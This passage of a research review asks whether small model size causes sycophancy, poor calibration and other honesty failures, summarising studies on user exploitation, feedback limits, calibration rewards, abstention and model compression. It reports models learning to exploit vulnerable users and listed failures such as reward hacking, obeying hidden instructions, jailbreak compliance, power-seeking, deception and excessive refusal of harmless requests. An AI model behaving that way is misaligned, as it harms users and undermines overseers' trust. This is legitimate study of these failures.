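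Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to answers that were bad for them in the long run. In Therapy Talk, the model acted as a life coach to people with problems such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking to stay thin. In the third environment, users asked about politics and liked answers that matched their ideology. A separate model rated how far each answer exploited the user. The final measure was the largest gap during training between these ratings for gameable users and for the others.

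| Environment | How the model could spot a gameable user | Correlation between size and exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | The prompt described the user as insecure and easily persuaded | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | The user's message sought approval | +0.81 |
| Political questions | The user's message seemed ideologically fixed | +0.72 |

Eshuijs and colleagues then changed Action Advice step by step to resemble Therapy Talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with size. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users had a small and unreliable effect. When they also removed the differences in writing style, the correlation came close to the one in Therapy Talk. They interpret this to mean that larger models respond better to explicit cues for caution but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

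Size alone did not produce the protective effect in Therapy Talk. Two base models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training developed gaps about as large as those of the smallest chat models, while chat models with 7 billion parameters showed little or no exploitation. GRPO can reinforce only answers that a model already produces, so safety training may have protected the larger chat models by making harmful answers rare from the start.

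A simple capacity account does not predict a relationship that changes direction with the wording of the prompt. However, the gap measures selective exploitation, so a small model that flattered every user equally would have a gap of zero. Part of the positive correlation may therefore only reflect larger models' ability to tell the two groups apart. Safe answers could also earn high rewards, so the reward did not require harmful behaviour. In both advice settings, for example, asking the user questions raised the reward.

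### Could human feedback carry too little information?

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, attributes the limit on information in feedback to the people who give it. A person must turn complicated values into a judgement, then express that judgement as a rating or a choice. Each step can lose information, and the feedback can carry no more than the more restrictive step lets through.

Suppose people could want any of *M* different things with equal probability, and the model has to identify which one from feedback that carries at most *C* bits. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, then gives

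error rate ≥ 1 − (*C* + 1) / log₂ *M*

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, the model must be wrong at least half the time. This limit applies to every method of interpreting the feedback, so neither a larger model nor a larger training set can lower the error rate below half. More training data can teach the model to interpret feedback better, but the feedback about each new target still carries only 4 bits.

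Those conclusions assume that the amount of feedback about each target is fixed. If three people independently judged the same target, they could supply up to 12 bits. The conclusions also assume that the context gives no clue about which target is correct. A model that has learned from its training text what people usually want would need less feedback, and a larger model may have learned more about this.

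Cao suggests that once a model has extracted the useful information, further training fits quirks of the feedback, and that reports of sycophancy are consistent with this. But the inequality only limits how small the error can be, and does not imply that the errors will flatter the user. The mixed-pair bias does push errors in a particular direction, and it persists even with perfect information about what raters prefer. If most raters share a misconception, collecting more of their judgements only reinforces it.

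### Reducing the failures without a larger model

Chen and colleagues ran a large test of whether any training methods could reduce ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They used AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to search for these methods. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

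The main score is the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that training closed. For example, raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and their scores are combined with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve all of them to score well. The values in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026).

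| Failure | Model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Stating what the model represents as false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Revealing private information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Seeking power | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
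| Making claims that a given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The best methods also improved results on tests that the agents had never seen. The sincerity result is especially clear because a model with only 2 billion parameters had the capacity to be far more sincere than it was. It also illustrates that a failed search for better methods is weak evidence that a model lacks capacity. According to Anthropic's summary, six experienced researchers proposed methods for the same problem, and these closed only 20% of the gap on average, though the researchers could not revise them after seeing results.

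Scores on the tests overstate the improvement in open-ended conversation. When another AI system invented new situations to provoke deception, the winning method lowered the average severity of deception from 7.5 to about 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues list several possible reasons why progress levelled off. One, which they did not test, is that a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters can learn only a limited amount of safe behaviour without losing ability.

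Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. General knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight methods. School mathematics scores did so for seven, but fell by 10 points in the model trained against exploiting flawed measures. Anthropic describes the fixes in its summary as not degrading capabilities, but the check rejected a method only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of the IFEval declines could be chance, but ten out of ten are hard to explain that way, even though some of the methods started from the same model.

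The proposal for reducing deception gives a reason for this loss that does not involve capacity. A model that learns to ignore pressure added to a question may also learn to ignore a harmless request added to it, such as "answer in one sentence". The proposal therefore included examples of legitimate requests that the model should follow.

For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues also varied the training objective while keeping the same 2-billion-parameter model. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap when the agents could construct their own data and 6.0% when they could use only public data. Also allowing a loss that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a frozen copy of itself raised the result to 18.7%. With no restrictions, it reached 26.4%. Most of the successful methods in that run used steering to make the frozen copy less sycophantic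 before training the model to imitate it. Each condition had only one run, but the gain is large, and model size cannot explain it.

The tension with helpfulness also persisted at larger sizes. In a separate search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable method closed 23% of the gap for deception and 17% for sycophancy. Another method closed 49% and 65%, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused more harmless requests. The same pattern appeared at 72 billion parameters. The researchers do not claim to have found a limit, since a better method might achieve the larger gains without extra refusals.

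### What a small model needs to know

The capacity account is most convincing where honesty depends on knowledge. A model that has never learned the capital of Australia cannot reliably correct a user who names the wrong city. Capacity here means how many facts the parameters can store, and width may matter much less.

Missing knowledge can also make a biased reward more harmful. In the earlier table, the same reward raised agreement from 1% to 3% in a model that nearly always corrected the user, and from 50% to 73% in one that was unsure. If the first model is larger and the second smaller, the difference between them would look like an effect of size alone, although neither would become more sycophantic without the reward.

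The sycophancy results hint at this limit. The score combined three tests: feedback on a user's work, judgements about a user's conduct, and factual questions. The best method closed 68% of the gap on the first and 33% on the second. The geometric mean of the three was 26.4%, so the method must have closed only about 8% of the gap on factual questions. A 2-billion-parameter model may not have stored many of the answers, though the training methods could also have suited that test poorly.

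Chen and colleagues excluded any combination of model and failure in which the original model scored below 0.05 on one of the tests, because such a low score might reflect a missing ability. Their results show that many failures of honesty in small models can be fixed without increasing the model's size. But it is hard to tell how common capacity limits are, because the study left out the cases where they were most likely.

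## Does reasoning training harm calibration because the model is too small?

Small model size seems to be a minor cause of poor calibration after reasoning training. This training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching a correct final answer after writing out its reasoning. Afterward, the model often reports near certainty whether its answer is right or wrong. But researchers have removed much of this overconfidence from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by changing the reward, with little loss of accuracy. In this section, capacity means parameter count.

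The problem also affects large models. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four leading reasoning models of early 2025, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The models often stated confidence above 85% in wrong answers and became more overconfident when they reasoned longer. Asking them to look for flaws in their reasoning improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

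### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups a model's answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Lower is better on both.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right.

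| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 |

In the first row, each right answer contributes 0.01 to the Brier score and each wrong answer 0.81, for an average of 0.33.

The second row has a perfect ECE, although the confidence doesn't indicate which answers to trust. Even a tiny network could achieve this by always stating its average accuracy. The Brier score is more likely to reveal too little capacity, because the model must distinguish its better answers from its worse ones to score below 0.24.

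ECE can also change when confidence stays the same. If a model's confidence is always 95%, its ECE is 0.05 on a test where it gets 90% right and 0.65 on one where it gets 30% right. A smaller model can therefore look worse calibrated just because it makes more mistakes.

### Why the reward matters

When only correctness counts, an answer earns *y*. The confidence *q* does not appear in the reward, so a correct answer earns one point whether the model states 1% or 99%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

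reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Let *p* be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected penalty is then

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The model's stated confidence does not affect the first term. The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the best policy is to state the true chance of being right.

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns 0.01.

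The penalty alone would have the opposite effect, because it would be 0.24 for the 60% answer, 0.09 for the 10% answer, and zero for an answer that was certain to be wrong and given with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

The weight of the penalty matters for the same reason. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Brier penalty is safe only if it counts no more than correctness. If it counts double, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, given with 40% confidence, earns 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns zero. This reward makes accuracy and calibration conflict whenever the model is unsure enough, whatever its size.

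A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw. Damani and colleagues trained a model with this penalty, and in a guessing game with five options it almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. A model trained with the Brier penalty kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. The logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse on ordinary questions.

### The same model with a different reward

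In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to work with incomplete evidence. In a second experiment, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems. The last two columns of the table average its results on five or six tests from outside the training domain.

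| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (original model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
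| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Ordinary reasoning training lowered ECE on HotpotQA and increased it on the other tests. The drop on HotpotQA did not come from the model learning to state lower confidence when it was more likely to be wrong, since nearly all its stated confidences were between 90 and 100%. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence has an ECE of exactly 0.37.

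The model trained with the penalty outperformed the original on both reasoning and calibration in every comparison in the table. By the existence test, a 7-billion-parameter model can therefore gain reasoning ability without losing calibration.

The comparison with correctness-only training is more mixed. After HotpotQA training, the penalised model was more accurate and better calibrated on the other tests, but 0.9 points less accurate on HotpotQA itself. That test had only 1,000 questions, so chance could explain the difference. The largest loss in accuracy was 1.6 points, on the other tests after mathematics training. There may therefore be a small tradeoff in models of this size, but it cannot explain the difference between an ECE of 0.37 and 0.03.

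The result held for two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, the penalty reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09, while accuracy fell from 61.7% to 61.3%. With Qwen3-8B, ECE fell less, from 0.36 to 0.23, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

The reward accounts for most of the penalised model's improvement in calibration. The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, and so used 249 tokens per answer instead of 92. That extra computation might have compensated for a lack of capacity, but without the analysis the model used only 113 tokens and still had an ECE of 0.09. Adding an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

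One apparent loss of accuracy was largely a formatting error. Before the mathematics training, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty. This version had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy on the other tests fell to 43.8%. They first attributed the drop to forgetting, then noticed that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

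Optimization can also create a conflict between accuracy and calibration. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), once training that rewards only correctness has made a model overconfident, the weight changes that improve accuracy tend to worsen calibration, and vice versa. The paper proposes rewarding the tokens that contain the reasoning separately from those that state the confidence.

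Damani and colleagues tried a version of this separation by starting from the correctness-only model and applying the Brier penalty only to the analysis and stated confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but the stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Training for both goals from the start worked better. The two methods differ in their starting point as well as their use of the reward, but both used a model of the same size.

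### Does a model sound as confident as it is?

A model can also mislead users through its wording. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive a model's language is with its internal confidence, regardless of whether the answer is right. They scored each reasoning step as

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

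Another language model rated decisiveness from 0 to 1. Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways: from hidden states combined with token probabilities, from token probabilities alone, and from whether the model produced a consistent step when it continued again from the same point.

Size made little difference. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was more faithful than the 32-billion-parameter QwQ on two of the three estimates (0.771 against 0.734, and 0.784 against 0.759). It was slightly less faithful on the third (0.660 against 0.674).

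Training made more difference than size. Gani and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, using the estimate based on hidden states.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
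| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning version | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions hesitated and corrected themselves more often, but their internal confidence did not fall. They may have copied the style of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning without the uncertainty behind it. Their wording was too cautious for their internal confidence, and this mismatch appeared without any change in model size.

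The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was distilled from the reasoning of a 671-billion-parameter teacher, but it did not inherit the teacher's way of expressing confidence. On SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult set of expert questions, the student was less accurate than the teacher but more decisive, and its token probabilities indicated higher confidence. Still, its wording matched its internal confidence about as well as the teacher's did. Faithfulness, which measures this match, was 0.785 for the student and 0.736 for the teacher on HLE, and 0.766 and 0.769 on SuperGPQA.

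Gani and colleagues also compared the student with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base. On HLE, Qwen3-8B had a faithfulness of only 0.546 because its language was far less decisive than its token probabilities. Distillation had made the student sound more certain and lowered its internal confidence, so its language and confidence matched more closely. Qwen3-8B's lower score was therefore not due to its size.

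A faithful model can still be badly calibrated. The student answered only 6% of the HLE questions correctly, but its average decisiveness was 0.68 and its internal confidence was at least 0.65 on all three estimates. Which traces count as faithful also depends on the estimate used. Across traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities but at only 0.10 with confidence based on resampling.

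### Changing when a model abstains

Declining to answer is a simpler way to express uncertainty. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) studied questions that lack a necessary premise. Its training example asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the rate only for the time after the sixteenth minute.

They made a frozen copy of the model and gave it a two-sentence instruction to answer the question if it was answerable and otherwise abstain. The original model then attempted the payphone problem without the instruction, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. They made ten updates, each using 32 attempts at this one problem. The training didn't need a correct answer or a label marking the question as unanswerable.

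The table gives the share of correct responses on 744 test questions, where abstaining is correct if the question is unanswerable.

| Model | All questions, before → after | Unanswerable | Answerable | Instruction only, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7% → 73.1% | 53.5% → 64.1% | 84.7% → 83.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.9% → 86.6% | 47.0% → 86.1% | 90.6% → 87.1% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% → 87.4% | 47.8% → 85.9% | 92.1% → 89.1% | 83.9% |

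To see what had changed in the 4-billion-parameter model, Li and Gu then trained linear probes on the original model's hidden states to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Given a random question of each kind, the probes ranked the two correctly 95.7% of the time, averaged across layers. The same probes scored 95.5% on the trained model, so the information about missing premises was already present before training.

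The original model also identified the gap in its written reasoning for nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but it answered anyway in 42.7% of those cases. After training, this figure was 4.5%. When Li and Gu restored the missing sentence in the training example, the gain disappeared and overall accuracy was 66.1%.

The change also required few independent directions in the weights. In a typical weight matrix, one direction accounted for about two thirds of the squared gradient. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the gradient was nearly orthogonal to the gradients for solving problems (cosine 0.05) and for refusing harmful requests (cosine −0.03). Xue and Mirzasoleiman similarly used rank-one adapters to add safety with little loss of reasoning. However, the change lowered the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' scores on answerable questions by about three points.

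The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained the least, and Li and Gu attribute its instability to lower capacity. Its overall score peaked at 80.4% after four updates, then fell to 73.1%, so a model of this size can do better than the final score, although choosing the best checkpoint by its test score would exaggerate what the method can achieve. All three models used the same learning rate and number of updates, so the smallest may have needed a lower rate or fewer updates. But even its peak was six points below the 4-billion-parameter model's final score, so size may still matter.

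### Averaging the weights from before and after alignment

Other kinds of post-training also damage calibration. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compares base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, then averages the two sets of weights in different proportions without further training.

The table shows one of the more accurate averages for each model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Each pair of numbers gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE. Confidence comes from the model's probabilities, not from a number it states.

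| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Average | Instruction-tuned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7, 0.06 | 28.1, 0.33 | 29.4, 0.15 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1, 0.04 | 32.8, 0.47 | 37.7, 0.22 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6, 0.06 | 43.1, 0.45 | 45.8, 0.19 | 70% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9, 0.02 | 29.8, 0.64 | 30.4, 0.16 | 30% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4, 0.02 | 39.8, 0.53 | 44.3, 0.22 | 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4, 0.04 | 47.8, 0.48 | 51.9, 0.22 | 50% |

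Every averaged model in the table was more accurate than both of its parents and recovered more than half of the lost calibration. By the existence test, the instruction-tuned models could have been just as accurate with less overconfidence.

Hu and colleagues conclude that averaging works better in larger models. The Gemma results fit that conclusion, but among the Qwen models, the 3-billion-parameter one gained most, at about five points over either parent. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gained so little that picking the best of several averages could explain part of their gains.

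The averages did worse on other measures, however. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma average in the table followed 41% of the precise instructions in IFEval, while the instruction-tuned model followed 77%. On a test of avoiding toxic text, the average scored about 43 and the instruction-tuned model scored 86. An average weighted 90% toward the instruction-tuned model followed instructions nearly as well as that model, but its ECE was still 0.43 and it scored 58 on the toxicity test.

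These results therefore do not show that one model of this size can be accurate, well calibrated, obedient and safe. They also do not rule it out, because averaging produces only intermediates between two existing models.

### What might still depend on size?

Among the instruction-tuned Gemma models, calibration gets worse as size falls, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.48 at 27 billion parameters, 0.53 at 12 billion, 0.64 at 4 billion and 0.66 at 1 billion. If these models are overconfident throughout, each one's average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 96%, 93%, 94% and 80% in the same order. The smaller models were therefore no more confident than the largest, but they got fewer questions right. In Qwen2.5, by contrast, the smallest model has the lowest ECE.

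The base models had an ECE of at most 0.07 at every size, but this does not prove that the smallest could judge their own answers. Gemma-3-1B got only 11.2% of the MMLU-Pro questions right. Most of these questions have ten options, so a model could achieve a low ECE by guessing and assigning each option a probability of about 10%.

A better test holds the calibration reward fixed while model size varies. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model of 8 billion. The reward compares a model's stated confidence with the share of eight sampled answers that are correct. ECE fell sharply at every size. Compared with a correctness-only reward, the calibration reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by one point on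 the mathematics problems most like the training data and raised it slightly on other tests.

This shows that even the 1.5-billion-parameter model had room to improve, but not that small models can become as well calibrated as large ones. The researchers stopped training when the reward levelled off, so the number of steps also varied, from 150 for the smallest model to 50 for the largest. *CALIBER* (2026) compares calibration rewards at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two models have different architectures, so it cannot isolate the effect of size either. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity may have to trade accuracy for calibration, and propose rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence for such cases. Their suggestion is a reason to design those rewards, but it isn't evidence that the limit exists.

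A small model could also fail because it has no internal signal of whether it is right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the hidden state after the question but before the first word of the answer. The probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did, including on kinds of factual question absent from the probes' training data.

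The signal may be present but poorly connected to the confidence the model states. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a study by Miao and Ungar in which the direction that predicted accuracy was nearly at right angles to the one behind stated confidence. Steering the model could bring its stated confidence closer to the probe's prediction. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the correctness-only model's stated confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities of its answer tokens ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time.

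Some evidence counts against a strong, general signal. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that confidence is harder to read with linear probes in mathematical reasoning than in trivia. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) gives the answer "Mostly Not" in its full title. It also cites earlier work in which probes for truthfulness transferred between similar tasks but failed on very different ones. The probe results above come from models with at least 4 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the smallest models.

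The clearest sign of a capacity effect comes from a side experiment by Damani and colleagues. They trained separate classifiers with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to judge whether a 7-billion-parameter model's answers were correct. Some classifiers read only the ordinary reasoning, while others read outputs that included a written analysis of uncertainty. The written analysis helped the smaller classifiers but made little difference at 7 billion parameters, apparently because a large classifier could infer the doubtful points from the reasoning itself. However, the classifiers judged another model's answers, and a small model may find it easier or harder to judge its own.

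## What do pruning, quantization and distillation reveal about capacity?

Two models of different sizes usually differ in their training as well, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Researchers can also study capacity by compressing a single trained model and measuring which qualities get worse.

### What each method removes

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. The simplest rule deletes the weights closest to zero. A popular alternative called Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, measured on a sample of text known as calibration data. A weight of 0.5 whose input has strength 2 scores 1, while a weight of 0.1 whose input has strength 50 scores 5, so Wanda deletes the 0.5 weight first. SparseGPT, another common method, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones.

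Deleting individual weights doesn't change the width of the hidden state, while structured pruning removes whole units, such as layers or dimensions. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of pruning on Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting half of the model's individual weights leaves about 4.5 billion nonzero parameters and the original width of 4,096 dimensions. A method that prunes width reaches the same number of parameters by narrowing the hidden state to 3,072 dimensions and shrinking the feed-forward blocks.

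Quantization keeps the weights but stores them less precisely. With a step size of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantizing to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for the weights that share a step size. The two most common methods are GPTQ, which compensates for rounding errors, and AWQ, which protects the most important weights.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student learns either to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token or from text the teacher generated. The developer changes both the model's size and its training signal, so a defect in the student could come from either change.

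| Method | Width | Nonzero weights | Bits per weight | Capacity tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning individual weights | Same | Fewer | Same | Parameter count |
| Pruning width | Smaller | Fewer | Same | Width and parameter count together |
| Quantization | Same | About the same | Fewer | Numerical precision |
| Distillation into a smaller student | Usually smaller | Fewer | Usually the same | Student size, mixed with the effect of the teacher |

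### Damage does not prove a limit

Suppose a network has two identical hidden units, and it multiplies the output of each by 0.5 and adds the results. If we delete one connection, the sum is half as large as it should be. But a network trained with a single connection would learn a weight of 1 and make no error. Deleting the connection caused an error because the original network had split the weight between two connections, even though one was enough.

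Xu and colleagues tested this at a realistic scale. They trained a model with Llama-3.1-8B's architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it and trained the rest on another 50 billion. They also trained the same reduced architectures from scratch, either on those 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of general ability.

| What the pruning removed | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
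|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (Minitron-Depth) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Width (Minitron-Width) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward units (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

With the same total amount of text, models trained from scratch did one to two points better than models pruned by removing layers or width, so some of the pruned models' errors were avoidable at that size. In the last two rows, the pruned model did better, so a small model trained from scratch may not reach the limit of its size either.

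Most studies of how pruning affects honesty or safety do not retrain the model afterwards, so they measure the damage before any recovery. The damage also depends on the calibration data. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76.8% to 36.9% when they calibrated on general web text, but only to 55.0% when they calibrated on reasoning problems. Its general knowledge score was also higher with the reasoning problems, at 56.9% instead of 48.3%. The reasoning problems included training examples from the mathematics test, which may have helped. But both pruned versions had the same number of weights, so a lack of parameters cannot explain the difference.

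### Small models have less to spare

Von Rad and colleagues also compressed Qwen3 models of different sizes. The table gives their accuracy on school mathematics.

| Parameters | Original | Half the weights (Wanda) | 4 bits (GPTQ) | 4 bits (AWQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 41.3% | 4.8% | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 69.0% | 12.1% | 49.7% | 67.8% |
| 4 billion | 84.5% | 57.8% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
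| 8 billion | 88.0% | 63.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| 14 billion | 89.3% | 79.0% | 86.7% | 87.5% |

After pruning, the smallest model kept 12% of its original accuracy and the largest kept 88%. We would expect this if small models use more of their parameters for each task and have fewer spare ones. It also fits the earlier finding that small models need a larger share of their neurons for each token.

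However, the test may exaggerate the difference because errors accumulate over a long solution. If a problem takes ten steps and the accuracy of each step falls from 98% to 90%, the share of correct solutions falls from 82% to 35%. A small model that starts with more errors per step can lose most of its score after modest damage.

The precision of the weights seems to limit a model less than their number does. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model was quantized to 4 bits, GPTQ lowered its accuracy by 19 points and AWQ by only about one. Since AWQ kept nearly all of the original accuracy, 4 bits were enough, and GPTQ's loss came from how it rounded the weights.

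### Does safety survive when performance does?

Von Rad and colleagues compared pruning, quantization and distillation on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for a total of 17 combinations of method and model. They scored each compressed model's performance and six kinds of reliability as percentages of the original model's scores. They then ranked the combinations to see whether models that kept more performance also kept more reliability.

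Truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with performance, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. Fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) had weaker correlations, and safety had almost none (−0.04). With 17 combinations, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the fairness and privacy results are not significant, but they don't rule out a moderate relationship. The 17 combinations are also not fully independent, because they come from only two original models.

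The high correlation for truthfulness results partly from the test's design. One of the test's four components consists of ordinary questions that a model must answer from memory, so a model that has forgotten facts loses points for both performance and truthfulness.

The safety result depends on how the score combines three tests, which measure whether the model refuses requests for misuse, resists jailbreaks, and avoids excessive caution (XSTest). The table shows several versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the 2:4 version, the pruning method Wanda deleted two of every four neighbouring weights.

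| Version | Refuses misuse | Resists jailbreaks | Avoids excessive caution | Combined safety, relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0 | 87.0 | 57.0 | 100 |
| Wanda, any half of the weights | 77.9 | 91.0 | 61.5 | 100.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.5 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 95.7 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 88.7 | 37.0 | 62.0 | 84.4 |
| Minitron-Depth, distilled | 36.0 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 86.4 |

Minitron-Depth refused less than half as much misuse as the original model, but its combined score was still 86.4, partly because it was also less cautious with innocent requests.

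Refusal of misuse did follow performance. In the published scores, its rank correlation with average retained performance is about 0.83, while the same calculation for the combined score reproduces the −0.04. The combined score's lack of correlation therefore comes from the other two tests, and the jailbreak results are doubtful. The automatic judge agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers. Also, 7 of the 11 distinct jailbreak scores in the published table match misuse scores there to the second decimal place, which suggests a copying error.

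Developers cannot rely on knowledge tests to detect a loss of safety. Minitron-Depth kept 92% of the original model's knowledge score but lost most of its refusals. Its smaller size may not be the cause, since the distillation text may have contained few refusals to imitate.

### A compressed model or a small one?

A developer with limited memory can train a small model or compress a larger one. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Its overall score is the average of the four. The last column of the table leaves out fairness.

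| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall | Without fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 65.7% | 27.6% | 62.4% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.5% | 40.9% | 69.4% | 71.8% | 64.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 bits (GPTQ) | 78.6% | 40.4% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.1% | 40.5% | 68.8% | 30.0% | 54.9% | 63.1% |
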